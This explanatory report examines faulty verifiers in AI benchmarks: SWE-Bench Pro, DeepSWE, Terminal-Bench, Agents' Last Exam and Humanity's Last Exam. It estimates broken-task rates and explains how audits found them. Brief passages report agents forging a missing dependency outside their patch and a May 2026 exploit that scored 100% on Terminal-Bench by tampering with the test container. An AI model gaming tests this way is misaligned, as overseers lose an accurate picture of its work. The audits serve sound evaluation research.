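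A broken task may therefore still be passable, but its result is hard to interpret. A model that scores 80.3% could have passed anywhere from 105 to all 249 of the broken tasks, so its success rate on the other 482 could be anywhere from 70% to 100%. Dividing the score by the share of sound tasks doesn't help, because 80.3% divided by 65.9% is more than 100%. Publishing the result for each task would let readers exclude the broken ones and calculate the success rate on the rest.

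### Other counts of faulty tasks

A LessWrong commenter, kimjune01, also audited the whole public set and concluded that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow. Some tests required the exact class names in the original code. kimjune01 didn't explain in the comment how the audit worked, so it is weak evidence for any particular number. kimjune01 had reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply.

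Aggarwal and Hu ran their two language models on SWE-Bench Pro as well as SWE-bench Verified, and flagged 258 of Pro's 731 tasks (35%) as too strict, compared with 23% on Verified. The extra requirements in SWE-Bench Pro had evidently not solved the problem. In more than half of the flagged tasks, though, the tests' only fault was requiring one of several valid outputs, such as a particular error message, so many good fixes might still pass.

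The true share could be higher or lower than 35%. The models caught 78% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks already known to be too strict, but Aggarwal and Hu could measure the false-flag rate only on Verified, where it was 4%. If the rate is the same on SWE-Bench Pro, correcting for missed tasks and false flags gives a share of 42%. A false-flag rate of 15% would bring it down to 32%.

Scale AI responded with a repaired version, SWE-Bench Pro V2, in autumn 2026. Dan and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642. They changed or removed 66% of the original set, but far fewer tasks had faulty instructions or tests. On 223 tasks, the only specific change was to grading files, often to stop the verifier from running unrelated tests. Another 21 had no confirmed defect. Excluding these two groups leaves 236 tasks, or 32% of the original set. This is close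 to OpenAI's estimate, although some of the changes to grading files also fixed faults that could cause a correct patch to fail.

| Audit | What it counted | Share of 731 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| kimjune01 | Unsolvable tasks | 15–24% |
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | Broken tasks of any type | 27.4% |
| OpenAI, engineers | Broken tasks of any type | 34.1% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Tests that reject some reasonable fixes | 35% |
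| Dan and colleagues | Tasks repaired or removed | 66% |

### What the repairs changed

Most of the repairs added a short statement of a requirement that the tests already enforced. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then tried to solve the task from the new text. Dan and colleagues kept the repair only if this solution passed. For example, the vuls instructions now include the requirement to remove the ".app" ending. No system had solved that task before the repair, and all five that tried it afterwards succeeded.

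The engineers loosened no tests and strengthened only one. They usually discarded a task if its tests were at fault. One discarded task asked for a cache, which stores data for reuse, but its tests covered only how the cache handled errors, so a cache that never stored or returned anything passed.

Dan and colleagues also blocked ways to cheat. During a run, the agent can connect only to the AI model, and the verifier tests its patch in a fresh copy of the project. When some agents couldn't download a piece of software, they forged a substitute outside their patch, so their work passed in the original workspace but failed in the fresh copy.

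On V2, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks, failing four. Each task is solved by at least one of the 11 systems tested, so none is impossible. This is good evidence that V2 rarely rejects correct work from the best agents. The 99.4% is not directly comparable with the earlier 80.3%, because the models are newer, the instructions contain more detail and 89 tasks have been removed.

There is less evidence about false acceptances. Dan and colleagues confirmed that every reference solution passes and every empty patch fails, but they did not systematically test patches that were nearly correct. They discarded 33 tasks because their tests were insufficient, and other tasks with the same fault could remain. Models may also remember the published fixes, and blocking network access can't prevent this.

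### DeepSWE's purpose-written tests

Datacurve released DeepSWE in May 2026. Its 113 tasks use 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so an agent can't find the fix in a project's history. Epoch AI describes the verifiers as hand-written programs that check observable behaviour and don't require a specific implementation.

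DeepSWE's tasks are also larger. Its reference solutions add an average of 668 lines of code across seven files, compared with 120 lines across five files in SWE-Bench Pro. Yet its prompts are less than half as long. They can be shorter because the person writing the tests knows what the prompt asks for and can leave other choices open. Borrowed tests are written before the prompt, so the prompt has to explain whatever they happen to require.

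To compare the verifiers, Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on each task. A language model judged whether each patch solved the problem. According to VentureBeat, SWE-Bench Pro's verifiers accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. The figures for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%.

VentureBeat also reports that about a third of SWE-Bench Pro's verdicts were wrong. That makes sense only if the benchmark accepted a wrong patch in 8.5% of all trials and rejected a correct one in 24%, for a total of 32.5%. If the figures were instead 8.5% of wrong patches and 24% of correct patches, the overall error rate would be between 8.5% and 24%. If both are shares of all trials, SWE-Bench Pro understated the models' true success rate by an average of 15.5 points, the difference between the two figures.

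These figures need independent confirmation, because Datacurve was comparing its own product with a competitor's and used a model, not people, to decide which patches were correct. The sample is also effectively smaller than the roughly 900 trials per benchmark, because all the runs on a task share one verifier. A few bad verifiers among the 30 could therefore produce many of the errors.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who had no stake in either benchmark, found a similar gap when selecting tasks with reliable tests for *SWEPatchTest*, a study of test writing. They had a language model read each task's description, reference solution and tests, then score the quality of the tests from 0 to 100. With a threshold of 80, they kept 110 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks (97%) and 461 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 (63%).

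Lu and colleagues also kept 278 of the 300 tasks (93%) in SWE-bench Multilingual, which also borrows its tests from project histories. By this measure, borrowed tests can do nearly as well as purpose-written ones, so many of SWE-Bench Pro's problems may come from how its makers selected and described tasks. Lu and colleagues don't report how often their model misjudged a task.

### Removing pieces of the reference solution

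Zhang and colleagues tested DeepSWE's verifiers by removing one block of changed lines at a time from each reference solution. If the shortened patch still receives full marks, the verifier may not be checking the behaviour those lines provide. After excluding seven tasks whose reference solution failed or got inconsistent results, they found that at least one shortened patch still received full marks on 36 of the remaining 106 tasks (34%).

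Zhang and colleagues treat every patch with a missing block as incomplete, but a block might contain only comments, tidy up old code or repeat a safeguard that exists elsewhere. When they removed single lines instead, a shortened patch passed on 50 tasks, and on at least 18 of those the removed line was a comment or documentation. They do not report checking the 36 tasks by hand.

They did make such a check on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, using reference solutions they had shortened or otherwise altered. The tests accepted 44 of the altered solutions, 34 of which were correct. DeepSWE's patches may behave differently, but the number of its tasks with a real gap could be well below 36.

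The method also gives each verifier many chances to fail. A solution that changes seven files has at least seven blocks, and Zhang and colleagues count the task if even one block is unnecessary for full marks. An agent would benefit only if it left out the same block. On SWE-bench Verified, too, gaps in the tests were far more common than agent patches that passed because of them.

The 36 tasks are therefore consistent with Datacurve's finding that DeepSWE rarely accepts a wrong patch from a real agent. But the other 70 tasks could have weak tests, because removing code doesn't check whether the tests catch patches that add a new mistake. Zhang and colleagues did not run the same test on SWE-Bench Pro, so their results can't show which benchmark accepts more incomplete work. The case for purpose-written tests is stronger on false rejections, where Datacurve's trials and Lu and colleagues'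 audit both favour DeepSWE. For now, a failure on DeepSWE is better evidence of a wrong patch than a pass is of a complete one.

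## Terminal-Bench and Agents' Last Exam: checking the finished state of a machine

Terminal-Bench gives the agent a whole working environment and grades the state the agent leaves it in, whereas SWE-bench and its successors grade a patch to one software project. The agent types commands into a terminal, a text window for controlling a computer, and may have to configure a network, analyse data or close a security hole. Terminal-Bench started in May 2025 with 80 tasks. Its maintainers have revised it often, so a fault in one version may not be in the next.

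| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder tasks with more checking |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks |
| 3.0 | Mid-2026 | 74 | New tasks, separate container for the tests |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | Longer time limits, 19 tasks repaired, 8 removed |

Each task has a written instruction, a container, a reference script and a set of tests. The container is an isolated software environment with its own files and programs, which anyone can rebuild from a recipe. The reference script is a list of commands that completes the task. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* that the agent sees only the instruction and the container. When the agent stops, the tests check the final state of the container.

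Scoring is all or nothing. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a guide to running that version, the agent gets one attempt and passes only if every test succeeds. Huang and colleagues write this as a product. If *c*ᵢ(*e*) is 1 when test *i* passes on the final state *e*, and 0 when it fails, the verdict is

*V*(*e*) = *c*₁(*e*) · *c*₂(*e*) · … · *c*ₖ(*e*)

Because the test results are multiplied together, one failed test gives the whole attempt a score of zero. Adding a test can catch more wrong states, but it can also cause the verifier to reject more correct ones. If a task has ten tests and each wrongly fails 1% of correct attempts, independently of the others, the verifier rejects about 10% of correct attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

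The tests check only the final state, so the agent can use any method. But that state also depends on things outside the agent's control, such as whether a download still works or how much memory the machine has, so a task that works on its author's computer can be impossible on someone else's.

### What the maintainers repaired in version 2.0

A working solution to the download-youtube task in Terminal-Bench 1.0 could fail the next day because YouTube kept changing its defences against automated downloads. Merrill and Shaw (2025), in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, give this as an example of the problems that led them to replace version 1.0. People and language models both checked the version 2.0 tasks before release, but six months later the maintainers had to correct 28 of the 89 tasks (31%).

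The release notes, *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), sort the defects into three groups. Nine tasks relied on something outside the container that had changed since the benchmark's release. In eight, at least one valid approach could not finish consistently because the task provided too few resources. In the rest, the instructions did not match the tests. The query-optimize instructions, for example, specified PostgreSQL, but the tests required output from Spark SQL, a different database system.

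If no task belongs to more than one group, 17 of the 28 had a fault in the environment. Reading the instruction and tests might not reveal such a fault, and a task that ran successfully on the day of release could still develop one later.

Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, compared 19 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1. Scores rose by up to 12 points, or about 11 tasks, and after the repairs each task had been solved by at least one agent. The faults in version 2.0 had therefore made agents look weaker than they were. They had little effect on the ranking, which had a correlation of 0.958 between the two versions (1 would mean an identical order).

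### Time limits and hardware

Anthropic measured the effect of hardware by running Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six allocations of computing resources. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the smallest and largest allocations, according to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a summary of the study. That is more than the 4.9 points that separated Claude Fable 5 from Claude Opus 4.8 on version 2.1.

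Giving agents up to three times the specified resources mainly prevented spurious failures. Beyond that, extra resources helped agents solve problems they could not solve before. A larger machine can therefore make a task easier as well as more reliable, so benchmark makers have to decide how much computing power a task allows and keep it the same for every agent.

Time limits can affect scores even more. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that passes commands and their output between the model and the container. On version 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues found that switching from the Codex harness to Terminus 2 lowered the same OpenAI model's score by up to 29.9 points. Giving the agent more time per task closed the gap.

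The verifier is correct to fail an unfinished attempt. But if the benchmark is supposed to measure whether a model can do the work at all, a short time limit undermines what Zhu and colleagues call task validity, because a model with the required ability can still fail.

For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench maintainers ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources, then chose settings that would not affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach. They also removed two tasks that all the latest models solved every time, two that models refused, two with public solutions and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

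Removing tasks that everyone solves lowers scores even if the agents are unchanged, so results from versions 3.0 and 4.0 are not comparable. A change in the first version number now means that agents must be run again, while a change in the second means that only the verifiers have changed, so saved work can be regraded.

Regrading is possible because Terminal-Bench 3.0 separates the agent from the tests. When the agent finishes, the system saves its output files and copies them into a second container, where the tests run. This separation also makes the tests harder to tamper with. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit from May 2026 that scored 100% on Terminal-Bench without solving a task, because the tests ran in a container that the agent could modify.

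Even with the new settings, version 4.0 did not work everywhere. When Zhang and colleagues ran the reference scripts for all 66 tasks, 22 scripts failed their own tests, 10 produced no verdict and one environment failed to build. They attributed these failures to their set-up and excluded the 33 tasks rather than counting them as broken.

Later results support that decision. A leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page lists a system that solves 71.2% of version 4.1. If that version has the same 66 tasks, as seems likely from its version number, at least 47 of them can be passed. So at least 14 of the 33 excluded tasks must work on suitable machines, unless changes to the tests in version 4.1 made them passable. Someone who ran agents in Zhang and colleagues' set-up without trying the reference scripts could easily mistake failures on these tasks for a lack of ability.

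### Skipped tests that counted as passes

Faults in the environment usually make correct attempts fail, but they can also let incorrect ones pass. Yin and colleagues screened 37 Terminal-Bench tasks for VerifierBench and rejected all of them. In 35 of the tasks, the parser that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

The tests run under pytest, a common Python testing tool. Pytest can skip a test that cannot run, for example because a required program is missing. It also has a separate label for tests that fail as their author expected. The parser treated both outcomes as success, so an attempt could pass even though a requirement had never been checked or the relevant test had failed.

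Yin and colleagues confirmed the problem in saved test output from 190 prepared attempts covering all 35 tasks. These attempts were not ordinary agent runs, so the count does not measure how much the fault raised any agent's score.

The test for another task, filter-js-from-html, had a similar weakness. It opens a page in a browser and looks for an alert, which would mean that unwanted JavaScript is still running. If the browser fails to start or times out, no alert appears and the test passes. In the last of the 37 tasks, cross-entropy-method, the same attempt passed on some gradings and failed on others.

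Yin and colleagues name the affected tasks but not the version of Terminal-Bench they used. The maintainers' announcements of versions 2.1 and 4.0 don't mention a parser repair. Merrill and Shaw replaced the original harness with a new system, Harbor, when they released version 2.0, and this may have removed the fault. Zhang and colleagues' audit, which covers version 4.0 and shares three authors with VerifierBench, does not report the fault. The finding is a reason to check older Terminal-Bench results, but there is no evidence that it affects version 4.0.

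### Altered end states in version 4.0

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the tests would detect mistakes on the 33 tasks that worked in their environment. They confirmed that, on every task, the reference solution passed and a no-op failed. They then created 133 altered end states in two ways.

One way was to shorten the reference script, either by keeping only its first three quarters or by deleting the last line that appeared to do something. The other was to let the script finish and then damage one output file. Depending on the file type, the researchers multiplied a number by 1.1, removed a record, cut off the last tenth of the file, emptied it, or changed a comparison, for example from "less than or equal to" to "less than".

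The tests rejected 89 of the altered states and accepted 44, but most of the accepted states were still correct. The alteration had no practical effect in 15 of the 44. Zhang and colleagues examined the other 29 by hand and found that 19 still met every requirement of the task.

A task from Terminal-Bench-Science, a related benchmark of scientific work, shows how this can happen. The agent must write a program that uses ultrasonic signals to locate damage in a plate to within 2 centimetres. One alteration to the reference program changed the condition "slope ≤ 0" to "slope < 0". The two conditions differ only when the slope is exactly zero, and the altered program still located the damage accurately enough, so a test that rejected it would have been wrong.

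That leaves 10 accepted states, on 6 of the 33 tasks, that broke a requirement. If all 89 rejections were justified, 99 of the altered states were wrong and the tests accepted about 10% of them.

This rate comes from prepared attempts, so it does not apply directly to real agents. Zhang and colleagues also chose the alterations by file type, without looking at what the tests checked, so a search aimed at gaps in the tests could find faults in more than six tasks.

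### How Agents' Last Exam turns professional work into checkable tasks

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) extends the same approach from terminal commands to professional work with desktop software. It contains 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, including finance, engineering and media production. More than 250 experts helped develop the benchmark, supplying projects they had already completed at work. Only 150 tasks are public, which limits contamination.

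The agent works on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs Windows or Linux. It can read files from an input folder but can write only to an output folder. A third folder, hidden from the agent, contains the expert's correct results. When the agent finishes, a program written for that task, called an evaluator, compares the output with the expert's results or with a set of criteria. It returns a score between 0 and 1, so an attempt can earn partial credit.

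Much professional work has no single correct result, so Sun and colleagues accept only tasks with something measurable to check. They would reject a request to design a role-playing game with monsters but accept one to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the maps, characters and events with the original. Experts also review each evaluator to check that its limits are neither too narrow nor too permissive.

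Whoever writes an evaluator still has to choose which features of the output it compares. Zhang and colleagues tested those choices on 82 public tasks that can run without a display, whose evaluators total about 43,000 lines of code. A language model read the code and reported 723 suspected faults. A second model then tried to refute each report, and the researchers discarded a report if there was any doubt, leaving 158.

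The researchers turned 70 of these into attempts and ran them through the evaluators. This confirmed 36 faults and refuted 2. One attempt failed to run, and 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks in the researchers' environment. The confirmed faults affected 27 of the 82 tasks (33%). Including the reports not confirmed by execution would raise this to 62 tasks (76%).

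The count of 27 tasks is more reliable. Since 36 of the 38 conclusive tests confirmed the suspected fault, many of the unconfirmed reports are probably right too. However, the researchers could test only the reports that they could turn into a concrete attempt, and these may have been more likely to be right than the rest.

### Full marks for wrong results

In one task, the agent processes transaction records and assigns them to customers. The evaluator compares five overall counts with the reference results but doesn't check which customer each transaction was assigned to. Zhang and colleagues assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". The counts still matched, so the attempt received full marks even though the assignments were useless.

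Another task asks for a survival analysis, a statistical study of the time until an event such as death or equipment failure. The agent must submit a script in the programming language R. The evaluator searches the script's text for five patterns that a proper analysis should contain but never runs it, so a single line of code that never executes can supply all five. Zhang and colleagues replaced the survival times with random numbers, and the evaluator passed the result.

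In a task on differences in gene activity, the evaluator is supposed to measure what share of the genes an agent reports are correct. But it includes only the truly relevant genes in the calculation, so an agent can report any number of wrong genes without losing marks.

Like CVE-Bench, these evaluators rely on a sign of success that failed attempts can also produce. Running the survival script and comparing its estimates with the reference would be a stronger test, as would comparing the customer attached to each transaction. Both would require more care to avoid rejecting valid alternatives, such as a different but acceptable statistical method.

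Of the 158 surviving reports, 91 concerned evaluators that were too lenient and 29 evaluators that were too strict. Another 19 concerned missing checks, which also make an evaluator lenient, and the rest involved crashes or inconsistent results. One of the overly strict evaluators gave zero to standard commands for Slurm, a program that schedules jobs on computer clusters. Most of the 158 reports were never confirmed by execution, so the ratio of 91 to 29 is less certain than the count of 27 faulty tasks.

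Audits confirmed faults in 33% of the tasks checked in Agents' Last Exam and 18% (6 of 33) in Terminal-Bench 4.0, but these rates don't show that Agents' Last Exam has weaker verifiers, because the audits used different methods. For Agents' Last Exam, the auditor read each evaluator and designed attempts to exploit its weaknesses, while for Terminal-Bench, the researchers applied the same general alterations to every task.

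The audit also doesn't show how often ordinary agents benefit from these gaps. In June 2026, Sun and colleagues reported an average full pass rate below 1% on the hardest group of tasks. Even if all of those passes were false, they would make up less than 1% of attempts. An agent trained on the evaluators' verdicts could get many more false passes, because training would reward it for exploiting the gaps.

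Scores on the public tasks are now much higher. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard for 122 public tasks, lists Gemini 4 Carbon with a pass rate of 45.9% and an average score of 77.4%, which includes partial credit. A pass rate that high could include many false passes, and finding them would require inspecting the work the evaluators accepted.

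## Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions with one reference answer

Exam questions avoid many of the problems of grading a patch or a finished machine, because the verifier only has to compare a short final answer with a reference answer. An agent may search the web or run programs along the way, but only the final answer counts. The reliability of the grade therefore depends on the reference answer being right. It may take a neurologist to tell whether a reference answer of "midbrain" is correct, even though anyone can check whether an agent's answer matches it.

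A wrong reference answer causes both kinds of error on the same question. The verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts any attempt that repeats the question writer's mistake.

In 2025, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the best-known benchmark of this kind. Its 2,500 questions cover mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Most require a short exact answer, and the rest are multiple-choice. A language model compares each reply with the reference answer, so a decimal can match an equivalent fraction.

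### A filter that lets wrong answers through

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) was designed to contain questions that models could not answer, because leading models already scored above 90% on popular older exams. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, with a $500,000 prize fund for the best ones. Before an expert could submit a question, several leading models tried it. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess.

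The experts made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped improve the questions and select the final set. They did not have to verify the writer's full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

The filter cannot distinguish a hard question from an easy one with a wrong reference answer, because in both cases the models' answers differ from the reference. If the reference answer to an easy question is wrong, every model can answer correctly and the question still passes the filter as too hard for AI.

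Let *e* be the share of submitted questions with a wrong reference answer, and *s* the share of the other questions that the models solve. Nearly all the questions with wrong answers pass the filter, because a model would have to make the same mistake as the writer to stop one. Of the sound questions, only 1 − *s* pass. The share of wrong answers among the questions that pass is therefore about

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*))

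If 5% of submissions had a wrong answer and the models solved 85% of the rest, 26% of the questions that passed the filter would have a wrong answer, five times the original share. These rates are made up, but with them about 13,500 of 70,000 submissions would pass, which is close to the real number. The share of wrong answers rises as models improve. If the models solved 95% of the sound questions, more than half of the questions that passed would have wrong answers.

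In practice, a writer could revise a question and try again, so the 70,000 attempts were not all separate questions. Revision can make an easy question harder, but it can also accidentally make it ambiguous, and the models may fail it for either reason.

The filter had raised the share of wrong reference answers, and only human review could remove them. The five-minute limit made that review weakest for the questions with the longest solutions, where mistakes are hardest to see.

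### How many reference answers are wrong

FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, audited HLE's chemistry and biology questions in July 2025. It compared the reference answers with published research, using both AI analysis and human review. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the audit found that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

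Phan and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. They had several experts review each question in a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions, and estimated that experts disagreed with about 18% of the reference answers. Counting every question with at least one dissenting reviewer would have raised the rate to 25%, much closer to FutureHouse's figure. In some cases, one reviewer knew of an old paper or a basic concept that confirmed an answer the others had doubted. Across all the public questions, Phan and colleagues estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4%.

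They also argue that some questions draw on the writers' own laboratory experience, which published research may not record. This is a fair objection to an audit based on the literature, but outsiders also cannot confirm those answers, so a model that disagrees with one could be right without anyone knowing.

The 15.4% disagreement rate may differ from the share of wrong reference answers, because a dissenting expert can be mistaken and reviewers can all miss the same fault. The rate is still high for a benchmark. If all the disputed answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score less than 85%.

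Physics has similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models solve physics problems, closely reviewed 99 HLE questions that require several steps of reasoning and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible. Given the sample size, the true rate among such questions could be about 10% to 25%.

### Rechecking all 2,500 questions

The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), comes from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, including the team that develops its Qwen models. It checked the benchmark in two stages.

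In the first stage, outside experts judged each question, its reference answer and the writer's explanation. Several leading models also tried each question eight times, which showed where they consistently disagreed with the reference answer. Alibaba's experts then weighed this evidence and accepted 668 questions without changes.

The second stage was for questions that looked faulty but repairable. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and models sometimes suggested more. Alibaba's experts chose one of these or combined several into a final version, without changing what the question was meant to test. They repaired 1,143 questions. The other 689 remain uncertain, because experts disagreed, the questions relied on unusual assumptions, or the reviewers lacked the necessary knowledge.

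The 668 accepted questions are only 27% of the benchmark, but the other 73% don't necessarily have wrong answers, since many repairs changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. The published scores can be used to estimate roughly how many text-only questions had their question or reference answer changed. For most models, the gain across all text-only questions was about 26% of the gain on the changed ones, so about 26% of text-only questions were changed in this way. Some of these changes only corrected notation, so the share with wrong answers is probably lower, unless many of the uncertain questions are wrong too.

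| Source | Questions covered | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology | Incorrect or misleading answers | About 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Expert disagreement after several reviews | About 18% |
| Phan and colleagues | Whole public set | Expert disagreement | 15.4% |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 physics questions | Incorrect or unphysical answers | 16% |
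| Zhai and colleagues | Text-only questions | Changed question or answer | About 26% (calculated) |

The audit was much less conclusive in some subjects than in others. Among the questions that failed the first stage, the reviewers judged 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of the biology and medicine answers to be wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they left roughly two thirds to three quarters of the answers undecided, so a low count of confirmed errors there would be weak evidence that the answers are right.

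### What the corrections did to the scores

Zhai and colleagues tested eight models on the original and corrected versions. They report average gains of 7 to 10 percentage points overall, and 30 to 40 points on items with a faulty question or answer. The table below gives results for seven of the models. Its last column is calculated from the other scores, using the 26% estimate.

| Model | All, original | All, corrected | Changed items, original | Changed items, corrected | Unchanged items |
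|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

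On the full set, the corrections broke a tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking but did not otherwise change the order of these models. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. On the changed items alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

The original answers thus lowered every model's score by 8 to 12 points but had little effect on their ranking. Someone using HLE to choose between two of these models would usually have made the same choice with the corrected version, but would have overestimated how far both were from expert knowledge.

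### Whether the corrections favour models

A model developer ran the audit, but the scores show no sign that it favoured the developer's own models. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points overall, slightly less than the seven-model average of 9.0. On the changed items, it gained 34.3 points, almost exactly the average.

The corrections could still favour answers that models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues used strong disagreement between models and the reference answer as a reason to recheck a question, so a wrong answer that models share with the question's writer would attract less attention. The experts could also see the models' work when deciding, and a confident, well-written solution might persuade someone who would not have reached it alone. To limit this, Zhai and colleagues did not treat agreement among models as proof, and left the final decision to the experts.

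One of their corrections shows how difficult the decision can be. The question concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a "draft" model propose the next words and a "target" model accept or reject them. It asks how often the target should accept if both are the same model. The original answer was less than 100%, because the hardware performs the two calculations slightly differently. The auditors changed it to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory. An engineer who has seen these differences in practice could defend the original answer, but a model that applies the textbook formula would probably give the new one.

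In the table, Grok 4.1 Fast answered about 24% of the unchanged questions correctly and 43% of the corrected ones. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 31% and 47%, while Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same on both sets. The corrected questions seem to be easier, especially for weaker models.

Models could score higher on the corrected questions because the new answers lean towards what models say, but HLE's entry filter would produce the same pattern. The filter admitted questions that models got wrong, so an easy question could pass if its reference answer was wrong, and it became easy to score on once the answer was corrected. The unchanged group also includes the uncertain questions, some of which may still have wrong answers that lower the scores.

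The scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. A better test would be to have new experts solve a sample of the corrected questions without seeing any earlier human or machine answers, much as Dan and colleagues did for SWE-Bench Pro V2. The evidence that HLE contained many wrong answers is strong, since several groups found them independently, but without such a test the exact size of the gains is less certain.

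### Finding wrong answers from the pattern of results

Expert review is slow, so it helps to know which questions to check first. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for suspicious questions using only models' results. Item response theory, a statistical method from human exams, estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together.

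On a sound question, stronger test-takers are more likely to choose the reference answer. If they are less likely to choose it than weaker ones, the reference answer may be wrong. Land and Bikel describe the chance that a model with ability *θ* matches the reference answer as

*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>)

Here *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the chance changes with ability. The chance is close to *c* for very weak models and close to *d* for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fitted this curve to each question twice, once with *d* fixed at 1, so that a strong enough model always matches the reference answer, and once with *d* fixed at 0, so that it never does. They flagged a question if the second curve fitted better.

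The study used 114 models and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Most of the questions ask which of several replies to a user is best, and the others have factual answers. The method flagged 874 questions. Because nobody could review all the questions by hand, GPT-5.4 judged which labels were wrong after reading other models' arguments for and against them. It found that 81% of the flagged questions had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. GPT-5.4 may share mistakes with the models whose results raised the flags, so these percentages probably make the method look somewhat more accurate than it is.

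Some of the errors are easy to confirm. GSM8K is a set of school-level math word problems that other researchers later turned into a multiple-choice test. In one problem, Marin and Nancy each eat four apples a day, and the question is how many they eat in 30 days. The correct answer is 240, but the reference answer is 150, as if Nancy ate only one apple a day. The multiple-choice version also uses 150 as its answer and doesn't include 240 among the options.

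In another problem, a carriage ride costs $15 for the first paid hour, and "each hour after that is twice the cost". For three paid hours, the reference answer is $75, with the second and third hours at $30 each. Most models answered $105, doubling the price every hour. The wording allows both readings, so neither answer should count as wrong.

Converting a benchmark can also introduce errors. One calculus problem asks how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along its curved path, and the correct answer is 209.1 metres. When MMLU-Pro expanded the problem to ten options, the reference answer became 198.7 metres, even though 209.1 was still an option. JudgeBench, which tests how well models judge other models' answers, then reused the wrong answer.

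The method flagged few of the factual questions. It flagged 5 of the nearly 1,300 questions in the multiple-choice version of GSM8K, and Land and Bikel confirmed by hand that the three most suspicious were wrong or ambiguous.

It flagged 6 of 165 questions (4%) in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. One of the six asks for the ratio of silicon atoms in the outer layers of two stars. The reference answer is about 12.6, but most of the models that gave a different answer chose about 3.9. Land and Bikel did not have specialists check the six questions. They assumed that the reference answers were right and that strong models had chosen a plausible wrong option. The 4% is therefore the share of questions that deserve a closer look, and some of the other 159 could have errors that models share.

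GPQA Diamond has a clear advantage over HLE because it included a question only if two other experts independently reached the reference answer, whereas HLE's filter selected questions that models answered differently from the writer. Requiring expert agreement removes most careless mistakes, although it also excludes questions that only one specialist can answer.

Item response theory would be harder to apply to HLE because it needs enough strong models to show a clear pattern, and the best models in Zhai and colleagues' tests still missed more than half the questions. It also can't distinguish a question with a wrong reference answer from one that misleads only capable models, so Land and Bikel recommend using the flags to choose questions for human review rather than to change answers automatically.

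Known errors in a benchmark can also help detect contamination, because a model that often gives the same wrong answers may have seen them in training. On the questions about the best reply, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that scores replies, agreed with 78% of the labels that Land and Bikel had flagged, while similar models agreed with 38%. Skywork-Reward's training data is not public, so contamination is only one possible explanation.

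### Questions that anyone can check

An exam can also avoid the problem by asking questions that most people can answer. Many people can then check the same question without a doctorate or a literature search.

Such an exam could still include wrong reference answers if, like HLE, it admitted only questions that models failed, but an ordinary reader could find the errors.

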